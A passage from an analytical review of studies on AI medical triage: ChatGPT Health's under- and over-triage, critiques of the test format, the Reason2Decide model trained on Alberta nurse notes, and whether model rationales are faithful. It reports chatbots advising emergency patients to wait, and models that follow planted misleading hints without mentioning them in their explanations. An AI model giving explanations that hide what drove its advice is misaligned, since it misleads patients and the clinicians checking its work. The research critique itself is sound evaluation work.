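The 35% for people who could stay at home and the 48% for emergencies are the shares of responses that the chatbot got right, not failure rates. It over-triaged 83 of 128 stay-at-home responses and under-triaged 33 of 64 emergency responses.

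All 33 under-triaged responses chose C, which was one level too low, so none was severe under-triage. Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* told its readers, mostly GPs, that the chatbot had suggested staying at home or a routine appointment in some of these cases. It also said that the chatbot under-triaged more than half of all cases, but the share was 9% across the 480 responses for which only one letter was correct.

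Over-triage of people who could stay at home depended heavily on whether the chatbot had test results. It told 61 of 64 that they needed a doctor when it had no results, and 22 of 64 when it did. Most of these errors would lead to an unneeded appointment. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the chatbot sent nobody without an emergency to the emergency room. But it must have sent some patients who needed a doctor within a day or two, because 35 responses about them were too urgent and the only more urgent option was the emergency department.

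#### Four emergency vignettes

The emergency figure comes from four vignettes, which present two cases with and without test results. One case is an asthma attack and the other is diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. A peer reviewer objected that four vignettes were too few for such a prominent claim. Ramaswamy and colleagues responded by testing four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The chatbot recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses.

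Adding these to the original 64 would reduce the under-triage rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. This isn't the true rate for emergencies either, because the researchers chose the mix of cases and ran the extra tests more than two weeks later, possibly on a different version of the model. The rate also depends on what counts as an emergency. In 12 other cases, including suspected appendicitis and bleeding in the gut, the doctors accepted either C or D, and the chatbot almost always gave one of the two.

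The 16 versions of each vignette describe nearly the same illness, so they make the estimate much less precise than 16 independent cases would. Under-triage in the four vignettes was 94%, 81%, 31% and 0%. If all 64 responses were independent, the overall rate of 52% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Treating each vignette as a single observation gives a margin of about 70 points, so the interval covers everything from 0% to 100%. This calculation is crude, but it supports the reviewer who wrote that the chatbot was not really being tested 960 times.

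People have done about as badly in similar tests. Telephone triage was safe in an average of 46% of simulated high-risk calls. The chatbot arguably had the easier task, because it received the important facts in one message while the triagers had to ask for them.

### Explanations that name the danger

The patient in the asthma case was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the fuller vignette, the patient could breathe out at just over 60% of their best rate and had slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood. Ramaswamy and colleagues regard these findings, together with low oxygen, as a sign that breathing may soon fail.

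The chatbot's explanations often described the danger. One described the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, and another called the patient's condition "unstable". They also mentioned that the patient could still speak in full sentences and was not using the neck muscles to breathe. The chatbot chose C in 13 of 16 responses with test results and 15 of 16 without them.

In the other case, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes was thirsty and slightly sick, and blood tests showed diabetic ketoacidosis. Five of 16 responses said the patient could wait 24 to 48 hours. One of the five described the pattern as "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis". Several mentioned reassuring details, such as normal potassium or the ability to keep down sips of water. When the researchers left out the test results, the chatbot recommended the emergency department all 16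 times.

The chatbot did worse when it had results proving the emergency, which seems odd. The researchers suggest that normal values among those results may have led it to rate the case as less urgent. The difference comes from only five responses, though, and across both cases the effect of adding results was not statistically significant. Four of the five were about Black patients, a split that chance could easily produce. The study found no significant effect of race, but Ramaswamy and colleagues say they cannot rule out a clinically important one.

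A nurse reading the words "diabetic ketoacidosis" could spot the mistake at once, because the condition needs emergency care even when mild. A patient may not know this, and the explanation then makes waiting sound like a considered decision. The explanation's value as a check therefore depends on what the reader already knows. The explanations do not quite contradict the recommendations, since they give reasons to think the danger is not immediate. The test could not show whether those reasons actually determined the letter chosen. The confidence scores did not help identify wrong answers.

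Normal test results may also have affected a separate safeguard, a banner linking to a suicide crisis line. The researchers tested it with 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and it appeared for only four. In one case where the patient had thought of a method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette included no test results and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones.

### Friends who play down the symptoms

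The study also reported an odds ratio of 11.7 for the effect of a friend or relative who played down the symptoms. The figure covers changes in either direction from the chatbot's original advice, and only for the vignettes with two acceptable letters. Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, wrongly describe it as the effect on changes to less urgent advice.

The advice changed in 8 of 240 responses without such a comment (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3%). A change was therefore four times as likely, and the odds ratio calculated directly from these counts is about 4.5:

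(32 / 208) / (8 / 232) ≈ 4.5

The published figure of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.7 to 36.6, because there were so few changes.

Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care. Only three of the 480 responses to these vignettes recommended less urgent care than either acceptable answer. Where the doctors had agreed on a single answer of C or D, under-triage was slightly less common with a reassuring comment (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), a difference that chance could explain. The comments clearly made the chatbot less consistent in borderline cases, but these results provide little evidence that they made it less safe.

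### Fabricated details

For their workshop benchmark, Marimuthu and colleagues reused ChatGPT Health's recorded answers to 78 vignettes, including the textbook emergencies, and compared them with the answers of four small open models. ChatGPT Health had the highest accuracy (84.6%) and the lowest under-triage rate (5.1%).

These figures are compatible with the 52%. The 5.1% is a share of all 78 vignettes, and the emergency department was the only correct answer in just 12 of them. Another 34 had two acceptable answers, which makes high accuracy easier to achieve. The benchmark also left out the variations in race, comments and access to care.

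Its most striking result is that 69.2% of ChatGPT Health's explanations contained fabricated clinical details. This could be read to mean that the chatbot regularly invented symptoms or test results. One of the paper's examples does show such an invention, but it came from a different model, Mistral 7B, which told a patient about an abnormal clotting test that the message never mentioned.

But the definition of fabrication is much broader. Marimuthu and colleagues asked another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, whether each explanation introduced any clinical detail missing from the patient's message. A diagnosis counts as such a detail, so if a patient lists blood results and the chatbot correctly identifies diabetic ketoacidosis, the explanation can count as fabricated. Marimuthu and colleagues acknowledge that their test also catches reasonable inferences.

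In the paper's other example, a 29-year-old man caring for a six-week-old baby reported suicidal thoughts, and Mistral 7B suggested postpartum depression or anxiety. The paper calls this diagnosis biologically impossible. Yet the Mount Sinai study's case list includes what appears to be the same case, a sleep-deprived new parent with suicidal thoughts, and gives the diagnosis as a postpartum mood disorder. Mistral also mentioned hormonal changes, which do fit a man less well.

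The test is also harder to pass when the message includes medical test results that need interpreting. Only 10.3% of ChatGPT Health's explanations passed in those cases, compared with 51.3% when the message contained only symptoms. Length may matter too, since the pass rate of Gemma 2 9B, another of the models, rose from 43.6% to 74.4% when it had to keep its reasoning to two or three sentences. The 69.2% failure rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health makes things up.

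The benchmark's coherence measure is more relevant to the problem in the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. Llama rated the explanation as supporting the chosen letter in 52.6% of ChatGPT Health's responses. That would be a serious weakness if the ratings were right, but they come from one small model, which Marimuthu and colleagues want to improve on. The paper calls its test for added details a "faithfulness rate", but an explanation can pass without giving the real basis for the recommendation.

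### Answering with a letter or in sentences

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether requiring a single-letter answer had caused many of the errors. In early versions of the paper, they used a bolder title that attributed the errors to the format and "not model capability", and they presented natural conversation as a remedy. They withdrew that claim as a general one after a second experiment gave a different result.

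Their first experiment used 17 cases they had written with help from language models. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored 6.4 percentage points higher on average with natural messages and free-text answers than with the restrictive format. In another test, the researchers gave each model an asthma case 25 times with lettered answer choices and 25 times with free-text answers. All five models recommended emergency care in every free-text run. With lettered choices, the two Claude models still did so every time, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in six runs, GPT-5.2 in four and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none.

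That is a large difference for a change in the answer format alone. But the researchers used their own asthma case, not one from the Mount Sinai study, and they say the wording of their cases may have hinted at the answer.

#### The original vignettes

The second experiment tested six models on the 60 original vignettes with four prompts: the original, the original without its answer instructions, a rewrite in the style of a patient's message, and that rewrite with an instruction to answer only with a letter. Two language models converted the free-text answers into letters. Overall accuracy was 81.8% with the original prompt, 78.7% with the rewrite when the models answered in free text, and 84.4% with the rewrite when they answered with a letter.

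The table shows how many responses to the four emergency vignettes recommended the emergency department. Where there are two numbers, the two judges disagreed.

| Vignette | Original prompt | Rewrite, free text | Rewrite, letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with results | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
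| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

This time free text appeared to make the models less safe, but every free-text answer counted as under-triage recommended same-day care. The scale had no level between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now", so the judges put same-day care in the less urgent category. Japan's telephone scale, with limits of one, six and 24 hours, would have recorded the advice more accurately.

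For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis but no test results, the models' typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately and be seen that day, but to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. Across all the vignettes, 60% of free-text answers made the decision depend on information the model did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient. Reducing such a plan to one letter loses much of its content. But the plan leaves part of the triage to the patient, who may misread a meter or put off the test.

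The format may also have changed the advice itself. Each format required a new response, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not separate changes in the models' recommendations from changes in how the judges scored them. Instructions can matter as much as format. When the researchers told GPT-5.3 Instant to separate how serious a condition was from how soon it needed care, and to choose one of four dispositions, its accuracy was 90.0% in a single run, compared with about 74% in ordinary free text.

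#### Whether the asthma case was an emergency

The two groups also disagree about the correct answer for the asthma patient. A physician on Fraile Navarro's team did not think the patient necessarily needed an emergency department. Ramaswamy and two colleagues had agreed that the patient did, citing asthma guidelines. Their position seems stronger for the vignette with test results, because it rests on specific warning signs. Their answer is the same for the symptoms-only vignette, but it is harder to defend there because those measurements are left out.

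The choice greatly changes the headline under-triage rate. Without the symptoms-only asthma vignette, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 18 of 48 emergency responses (37.5%). Without either asthma vignette, it did so in 5 of 32 (16%).

#### The limits of the replication

The replication used only one version of each vignette, in which the patient was a white man, nobody played down the symptoms and nothing made it hard to get care. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of those four versions, or 25%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say this is the appropriate figure to compare with the replication's 17%, rather than the original 52%. They also tested models directly rather than through ChatGPT Health, which ran on GPT-5 mini at the time according to the original study's log, so their results don't show how the product would have answered in free text.

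Using a single version also removed a condition that can cause errors, a reassuring comment from a friend or relative. In a smaller check, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 versions of the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette with the original prompt. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in all eight versions without the comment, but in only one of the eight with it.

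This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that every structured run in its two sets of cases recommended the emergency department for ketoacidosis. It also suggests that reassuring comments can lead some models to miss clear emergencies, though they had no such effect on ChatGPT Health.

### Replies from OpenAI and the researchers

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that it was still available to only a limited number of users. The 40 million daily users cited in Mount Sinai's press release therefore seem to be people who ask ChatGPT about health, not just users of ChatGPT Health, which is how Marimuthu and colleagues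 describe the figure.

The objection about follow-up questions is reasonable, since a decisive fact such as the Dutch boy's fall may emerge only when someone asks. But a chatbot that can ask questions may still fail to ask the right one, as nearly all the Dutch call handlers did. In its two statements, as reported, OpenAI does not say how often ChatGPT Health recognises emergencies in a full conversation.

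Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Fraile Navarro's paper. They had already faced its main objection during peer review, when one reviewer suggested letting the chatbot answer freely. In their published responses to the reviewers, they defended the fixed choice as a way to get comparable answers. They accepted that it might suppress more qualified advice and added this to the paper's limitations. They also confirmed that they had not tried any other wording of the prompt.

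They also argued that the 52% was probably a lower bound, because real users would give less complete and less organised information. That seems plausible, but their own results do not support it well, since the chatbot recognised ketoacidosis more reliably from symptoms alone than with the full test results. Fraile Navarro's experiments are inconclusive on this point, as free text eliminated under-triage in one asthma case but increased it across the four original vignettes.

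### The product and the measurement

The ketoacidosis case with test results is the strongest evidence against ChatGPT Health, because the need for emergency care is not in dispute and the explanations do not seem to contain better advice than the required letter. The study published a short extract from each of the five under-triaged responses. Two advise medical assessment "soon", one mentions emergency care only if the patient keeps vomiting, and the other two include no advice on when to get care. The word limit may have shortened the advice, but the three extracts with advice on when to get care are clearly less urgent than the same-day plans in Fraile Navarro's experiment.

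In January 2026, ChatGPT Health could identify a dangerous condition and still advise the patient to wait. It also advised nearly everyone with a harmless complaint and no test results to see a doctor. It is not known how often real users received either kind of advice. OpenAI told Pulse that it continuously updates the model.

The 52% is a much weaker finding. It depends on two illnesses, a disputed standard for one of them, and a scale with no option for same-day care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that changing the format can move the measured rate from 17% to 50% on the same four vignettes. They did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't justify replacing the 52% with a lower figure for it.

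A forced choice is less artificial in telephone triage than in a consumer chatbot, because every call has to end with a disposition. If software recommends that a caller be seen today, or go to the emergency department if their ketones are high, somebody still has to find out whether they are high. A fair test would let the model ask for such information before it decides, with the patient's answers prepared in advance, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend. The scripted Dutch callers tested call handlers in much the same way.

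## A model that recommends and explains, trained on calls to Alberta's Health Link 811

In the test of ChatGPT Health, a general chatbot had to use a four-letter scale. A model can instead learn from past calls to recommend a service's own dispositions and give reasons for them. Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reason2Decide*, using notes from Health Link 811, the telephone health advice line in Alberta, Canada. Their model reads a nurse's note of a call, recommends one of 12 dispositions and writes a sentence explaining it.

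Health Link received more than 1.2 million calls in 2024–25, according to Alberta Health Services' *Answering the call* (2025), though some callers only wanted to book a vaccination. The agency's infographic *811* lists the most common advice as care at home, going to the emergency department, and seeing a doctor or other professional, each with a share of 30% to 36%.

The model works only from the nurse's notes, so it could not have detected the Dutch boy's fall unless the nurse had asked about it and written down the answer. The nurse may also have written the note with a disposition in mind and recorded the findings that supported it, which would make the nurse's decision easier to predict from the note than from the call. Hasan and colleagues tested the model only on past notes and describe it as decision support that needs human verification.

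### Training in two stages

Hasan and colleagues used three sizes of T5, a family of language models that turn one piece of text into another. The largest has 800 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is very small by current standards. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and so to a whole sentence. Training aims to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a reference text. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

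Stage 1 uses only notes and rationales. The vertical bar means "given":

Stage 1 loss = −log P(reference rationale | note)

After this stage, the model can write something that reads like a triage rationale, but it cannot recommend a disposition. Stage 2 adds the recommendation as a second task:

Recommendation loss = −log P(correct disposition | note)

Explanation loss = −log P(reference rationale | note and a stated disposition)

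Total loss = a × recommendation loss + (1 − a) × explanation loss

Here, the "correct" disposition is the one the nurse recorded. The weight a rises from 0 to 0.7 over the first 5% of stage 2 and stays there, so stage 2 begins with the task the model has already learned.

The model first predicts a disposition for a note and then explains that prediction, whether or not it is correct. If the model were trained to explain only correct dispositions, its training would not match its use, a problem known as exposure bias. To reduce this mismatch, Hasan and colleagues randomly replaced the correct disposition in the explanation prompt with the model's own prediction, and did so more often as training progressed.

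| Progress through stage 2 | Weight on the recommendation (a) | Chance that the prompt states the model's own prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 0.7 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.7 | 25% |
| 35% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 75% |
| 59% to the end | 0.7 | 90% |

They stopped at 90% to limit the damage from wrong predictions.

The reference rationale stays the same whatever the model predicts. Suppose a nurse sent a baby to the emergency department and the model predicts a doctor within 24 hours. The prompt then states the 24-hour disposition, but the sentence the model has to reproduce still explains why the baby needs emergency care. Such examples teach the model to ignore the stated disposition, while examples with a correct prediction teach it to match the rationale to that disposition. Whether the finished model's rationale matches a wrong prediction probably depends on how often its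 predictions were wrong during training, and the paper does not give that figure.

Hasan and colleagues also trained a version of the 250-million-parameter model that always saw the correct disposition in the explanation prompt. Its macro-F1, the paper's main score for dispositions, was 57.3, compared with 59.9 for the version trained with the schedule. The two versions' rationales were about equally close to the reference rationales in meaning (92.09 for both) and in wording (22.59 compared with 22.74). The researchers say the schedule is mainly meant to align rationales with predictions, but the clear benefit in these figures is to the predictions. They did not report a direct score for alignment in this comparison.

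### What a macro-F1 of 60.6 leaves out

The main experiments used about 171,000 notes for training, 21,000 for choosing between versions of a model and 9,700 for the final test. The table gives macro-F1 scores averaged over three training runs. One comparison method, from *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), trains a model to produce the disposition and the rationale as two separate tasks.

| Training method | 77 million parameters | 250 million | 800 million |
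|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositions only | 52.7 | 57.1 | 56.9 |
| Distilling Step-by-Step, version with the best macro-F1 | 52.1 | 54.5 | 59.4 |
| Distilling Step-by-Step, version with the lowest loss | 52.7 | 53.3 | 58.1 |
| Reason2Decide | 55.9 | 59.9 | 60.6 |

Reason2Decide did best at every size, but its lead at the largest size was only 1.2 points. The runner-up's score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over its three runs.

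The best untuned language model in the comparison, Qwen-3-32B, scored 28.0 despite being 40 times as large. It had to choose from a list of dispositions without having seen how Alberta's nurses use them. One option, "See More Appropriate Guideline", means the nurse should switch to a different protocol, and an outsider would struggle to guess when that applies. The gap therefore partly reflects unfamiliarity with Health Link's practices. Hasan and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models, so the gap is weak evidence of how those would perform.

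Macro-F1 starts from two proportions for each disposition. Precision is the share of the model's recommendations of that disposition that match the nurse's, and recall is the share of the nurse's uses of it that the model also chose. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the 12 F1 scores. Hasan and colleagues rely on it because the most common disposition had 33,633 training notes and the rarest had 239. A model that ignored rare dispositions could still have high overall accuracy, but ignoring them would greatly lower its macro-F1. The drawback is that a few notes can strongly affect the score. If the test notes had the same mix as the training notes, the rarest disposition would have about 14 of the 9,700 notes but account for a twelfth of the score.

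Macro-F1 also doesn't reflect how far apart two dispositions are. Suppose that 100 callers need an ambulance, 100 need the emergency department and 100 can stay at home. Model A swaps the dispositions of 20 ambulance callers and 20 emergency department callers, while model B swaps those of 20 ambulance callers and 20 callers who can stay at home. If they make no other errors, both models have a macro-F1 of about 0.87, even though model B tells 20 people who need an ambulance to stay at home.

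| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| F1, ambulance | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1, emergency department | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| F1, home care | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| People who need an ambulance and are told to stay at home | 0 | 20 |

A model that scores 60.6 could therefore be mostly confusing neighbouring dispositions, or it could be advising people with emergencies to stay at home. The paper's appendix contains the prompts and the definitions of the dispositions, but no rates of under-triage or over-triage and no table showing which dispositions the model confused with each other. The paper also does not report overall accuracy on the triage notes.

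Calculating those rates would take some judgement, because only seven of the 12 dispositions form a clear order of urgency, from calling 911 to home care. Others send callers to a particular service, such as a poison centre, a dentist or a labour ward. Someone would have to decide whether "Call Poison Center Now" is under-triage when the nurse sent the caller to the emergency department.

The training also ignores how serious each error is. The recommendation loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct disposition, so the loss is the same whether the rest of the probability goes to a neighbouring disposition or to home care. The trained model then in effect picks the most likely option. If it gave home care a probability of 55% and the emergency department 45%, it would recommend home care. A service that considers a missed emergency 50 times as bad as an unneeded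 referral should refer the caller whenever the probability of an emergency is above 2%.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes a way to find the cost ratio that a model's advice implies. The researchers ask the model how likely it is that a patient needs emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do. They then calculate which ratio best fits its answers across many cases. To apply this method to Reason2Decide, they would first need accurate probabilities from it.

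The scores also measure agreement with the nurse's decision, even when the nurse was wrong. Cooper, Schmaus and colleagues instead classed a Health Link emergency referral as likely appropriate if the patient reached the emergency department within 24 hours and staff there gave one of the three most urgent of five ratings. Referrals with a less urgent rating also counted if, for example, the hospital admitted the patient. This standard can identify unneeded referrals, but not patients whom a nurse wrongly kept at home.

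### The nurse's reason and the invented one

Health Link's nurses record a reason for each disposition, but for the experiments on the whole dataset, Hasan and colleagues used reasons written by a language model, apparently Qwen-3-8B. They gave the model the note and the nurse's disposition and asked it to explain the choice. Their examples, paraphrased here, show how much the model's reasons can differ from the nurses'.

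| Nurse's recorded reason | Language model's reason |
|---|---|
| Earache, with moderate or severe pain that treatment has not adequately relieved | Persistent severe ear pain without signs of infection needs timely evaluation to prevent complications and ensure the right treatment |
| Mild to moderate pain that is constant and has lasted more than two hours | Abdominal pain, bowel changes and recent confusion need urgent evaluation to rule out serious conditions |

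The nurses' originals consist of numbered conditions joined by "AND", and one ends in "yes". They read like protocol questions that the nurse has answered. A colleague could check them, for example by asking in the earache case whether the caller had taken enough of the right painkiller. The language model's version leaves out the inadequate earlier treatment. In the second case it mentions confusion, which sounds more alarming than two hours of constant pain and may be a better clinical reason for urgency, but nothing in the nurse's record suggests that confusion determined the disposition.

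The nurse's reason may not be faithful either. A nurse might decide that a caller sounds ill and then select the condition that fits. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which experimenters secretly switched the outcome of people's choices, and people then gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made. But the nurse's record at least names a rule that someone else can apply to the same caller.

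Hasan and colleagues conclude that synthetic rationales, written by a language model, can replace costly human ones. They compared the two using the smallest model and 12% of the data. Macro-F1 was 50.1 with the synthetic rationales, 50.8 with the nurses' rationales and 51.1 with the nurses' rationales rewritten as full sentences. All three versions used synthetic rationales in stage 1, so none learned from nurses' rationales alone. The result supports using synthetic rationales to help a model predict dispositions, but it does not show that they give a reviewing nurse the same information the original nurse would have given.

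#### Marks from another language model

Hasan and colleagues used Qwen-3-8B to grade rationales for 2,000 randomly selected triage notes on three scales from 1 to 5. The largest version of Reason2Decide scored 4.80 for coverage, meaning nearly everything in the rationale also appeared in the note. It scored 4.43 for what the paper calls correctness and 2.63 for overlap with the reference rationale.

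"Correctness" is a misleading name, because the judge assessed only how well the rationale fitted the model's predicted disposition. A well-argued rationale for keeping a heart attack patient at home could score 5. The overlap score lies between "almost no overlap" and "some but not most". The typical rationale therefore drew on the note and suited the recommendation, but its reasons were largely different from those in the reference.

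The judge was also grading imitations of text it had apparently written itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge can overlook errors that its own family of models tends to make. *CLExEval* (2026) measured how models favour their own work and found that HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model, gave its own answers an average score of 0.88, while other models gave them 0.79. Even GPT-4o-mini, the best judge by one of the study's measures, passed nearly half of the answers that the experts agreed were failures.

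*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) found that Qwen-3-8B gave a wrong reason for rejecting an incorrect option in 38% of its correct answers on a Spanish medical exam, compared with 13% to 19% for three larger models. These rates are all somewhat too high because the judge sometimes misread negatively worded options. Qwen-3-8B's task with the Alberta notes was easier because it was given the nurse's disposition in advance.

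These problems affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between training methods, because all the methods were trained on the same rationales and the same judge scored them all. So Reason2Decide probably does fit its rationales to the disposition better than the two versions of Distilling Step-by-Step (4.43, compared with 4.19 and 4.13).

### The gasping infant

The paper illustrates this lead with an infant who had repeated episodes of gasping for air. The nurse's disposition was "Go to ED Now". Reason2Decide recommended the same and reproduced the reference rationale word for word. One version of Distilling Step-by-Step wrote that the episodes "require immediate evaluation" but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 hours. The other version recommended the emergency department but described the infant's breathing as normal.

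The contradiction could arise because Distilling Step-by-Step produces the disposition and the rationale from the same note under separate instructions, so the rationale does not depend on which disposition the model picked. In this case the disposition was wrong and the rationale was closer to the truth. The rationales also disagree with each other. One mentions a fever and the other says there was none, and a nurse could check the note to see which is right.

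The words "immediate evaluation" would have been a useful warning to a nurse reviewing the 24-hour recommendation. When a recommendation and its rationale are produced separately, each can serve as a rough check on the other. Making the rationale depend on the recommendation weakens this check. If Reason2Decide had chosen 24 hours for the infant, its rationale might have cited stable symptoms and a normal appearance.

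Contradictions can also do harm, because they appear beside correct recommendations too. The nurse then has to work out whether to believe the recommendation or the rationale, and may change a correct disposition. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that the rationale contradicts 50 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones. A nurse who rechecks those 95 calls will find half of the errors. If only the 45 contradictions beside correct recommendations were removed, every remaining contradiction would mark an error. Removing only the other 50 would leave the nurse rechecking nothing but correct recommendations. Removing all 95 would leave the nurse to look for 100 errors among 1,000 equally coherent recommendations.

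The published scores do not show which of these happened, because Hasan and colleagues did not grade rationales for wrong predictions separately. If 30% of the predictions in the judge's sample were wrong, the overall average of 4.43 could combine an average of 4.9 for right predictions with 3.3 for wrong ones, and a poor fit would then give some warning. It could also combine 4.4 with 4.5, in which case the fit would give no warning. The first possibility is more plausible because the reference rationale was left unchanged in training, but the second is more plausible because the explanation prompt states the disposition.

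*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) did make this split for models that judge how persuasive images are. After training on reasoning, between 74% and 81% of the models' wrong predictions still came with rationales that matched the image and supported the prediction. Triage is a very different task, but Hasan and colleagues could do the same calculation using only the grades they already have and the nurses' dispositions.

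Some evidence suggests that people treat contradictions in an explanation as a warning. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a language model's answers. When the answer was wrong, participants agreed with it 83.3% of the time if the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time if it contradicted itself, so they usually missed or ignored the contradiction. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not assigned them at random, so other differences between the questions may explain the lower agreement. The participants were not clinicians, but other experiments have directly tested how clinicians respond to wrong advice.

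### Whether the stated reason determined the answer

A rationale that fits the disposition can still be unfaithful. Suppose the model had learned to send nearly every young infant to the emergency department because nurses usually do. It could recommend the emergency department for the gasping infant because of age alone, then cite the gasping as its reason. The rationale would be medically sound and match both the note and the recommendation. But the model would give the same advice for an infant with hiccups, which a nurse who trusted the rationale would not expect.

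*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that nobody can score faithfulness from the output alone. Researchers have to change the input and see whether the answer changes as the stated reason implies. In this case, they could delete the mention of gasping from the note and run the model again. None of Hasan and colleagues' scores involves such a test.

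There is also reason to doubt that this training would produce faithful rationales. The explanation loss rewards T5 for reproducing the reference text, which Qwen-3-8B apparently wrote to justify a nurse's decision, without access to T5's internal computations. T5's rationales could be faithful only if the factors Qwen mentioned were also the ones that determined T5's recommendation.

Reason2Decide chooses the disposition before it writes the rationale, so the written rationale cannot have contributed to the choice. Writing the rationale first could let it influence the choice, but it can also make predictions worse. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, trained models to predict dementia within five years from people's medical histories. They measured how often a model gives a higher score to someone who develops dementia than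 to someone who does not, where 0.5 is chance. The average frequency was 0.734 for models that gave only a prediction and 0.604 for models that wrote a rationale first. In a further test with Qwen3-8B, it was 0.676 with the rationale first and 0.788 with the same rationales after the prediction.

A clinical expert had rated those rationales as medically accurate and true to the records. Su and colleagues suggest that the risk factors a good explanation mentions may also be common among people who never develop dementia, so learning to write about them does not teach a model to predict who will develop it.

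#### Tests on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to list up to five reasoning steps and support each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

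That is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it first appears, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer, and a model can lose a clue it used and still reach the answer from the rest. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the steps' influence. They also found that blanking out a quotation turned wrong answers right at a higher rate than it turned right answers wrong, but ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to correct.

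Their test with misleading hints is more convincing. They added a line to the question stating that a wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. A triage note is unlikely to contain such a blunt hint, but it may well contain a relative's guess or the nurse's first impression. If such a remark determined the recommendation and the rationale listed only symptoms, the reviewing nurse would have no reason to question the remark.

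Researchers disagree about how much it proves when a model's explanation omits a hint that influenced its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that stated reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any short explanation leaves something out, and a one-sentence rationale leaves out a lot. Still, a rationale that omits the decisive influence is of little use to someone checking for mistakes, even if it counts as faithful.

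Results also vary with the model and the method. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared the parts of 30 medical exam questions that influenced a model's answers with the parts its explanations cited. GPT-3.5 had a moderate faithfulness score of 0.50 (interval 0.18 to 0.77), and newer models such as GPT-4o scored lower. All of these models are now old. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because tests make different assumptions and can give different results for the same model.

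A medical model can also do well on such a test. For 1,000 patients, *TRIAGE* (2026), which despite its name is about predicting risk from repeated medical measurements, erased measurements that a model's rationales cited. The more of these the researchers erased, the less the model's new predictions agreed with its original ones. Erasing the same number of measurements at random made almost no difference. When the model wrote new rationales, the sentences that depended on erased measurements largely disappeared.

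Hasan and colleagues could run nearly the same test on their 9,700 test notes. They would erase the findings that each rationale cites, separately erase the same amount of other text, and compare how often the disposition changes. The test would be even easier if a rationale cited a protocol question, because it would be clear from the question which answer should change the disposition.

#### No clinician judged the rationales

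Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation of the rationales "lacks human oversight". They call human verification essential in medicine and plan to add it. Clinicians would probably notice things the language model judge missed. In a small part of Afolabi and colleagues' study, five physicians found clear differences in quality between three models' answers to patients' questions, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well.

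Clinicians could judge whether "immediate evaluation" is right for a gasping infant and whether a rationale leaves out something dangerous, but they could not tell from reading the rationale whether the gasping had determined the recommendation. Su and colleagues' expert approved of rationales that made predictions worse, and an expert might well approve of the reference rationales from Alberta too. A panel of nurses would be more informative if its grades for the rationales behind wrong dispositions were also reported separately, and if the nurses did not know which dispositions were wrong.

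## A language model made to follow the nurses' protocol (ALLMTS)

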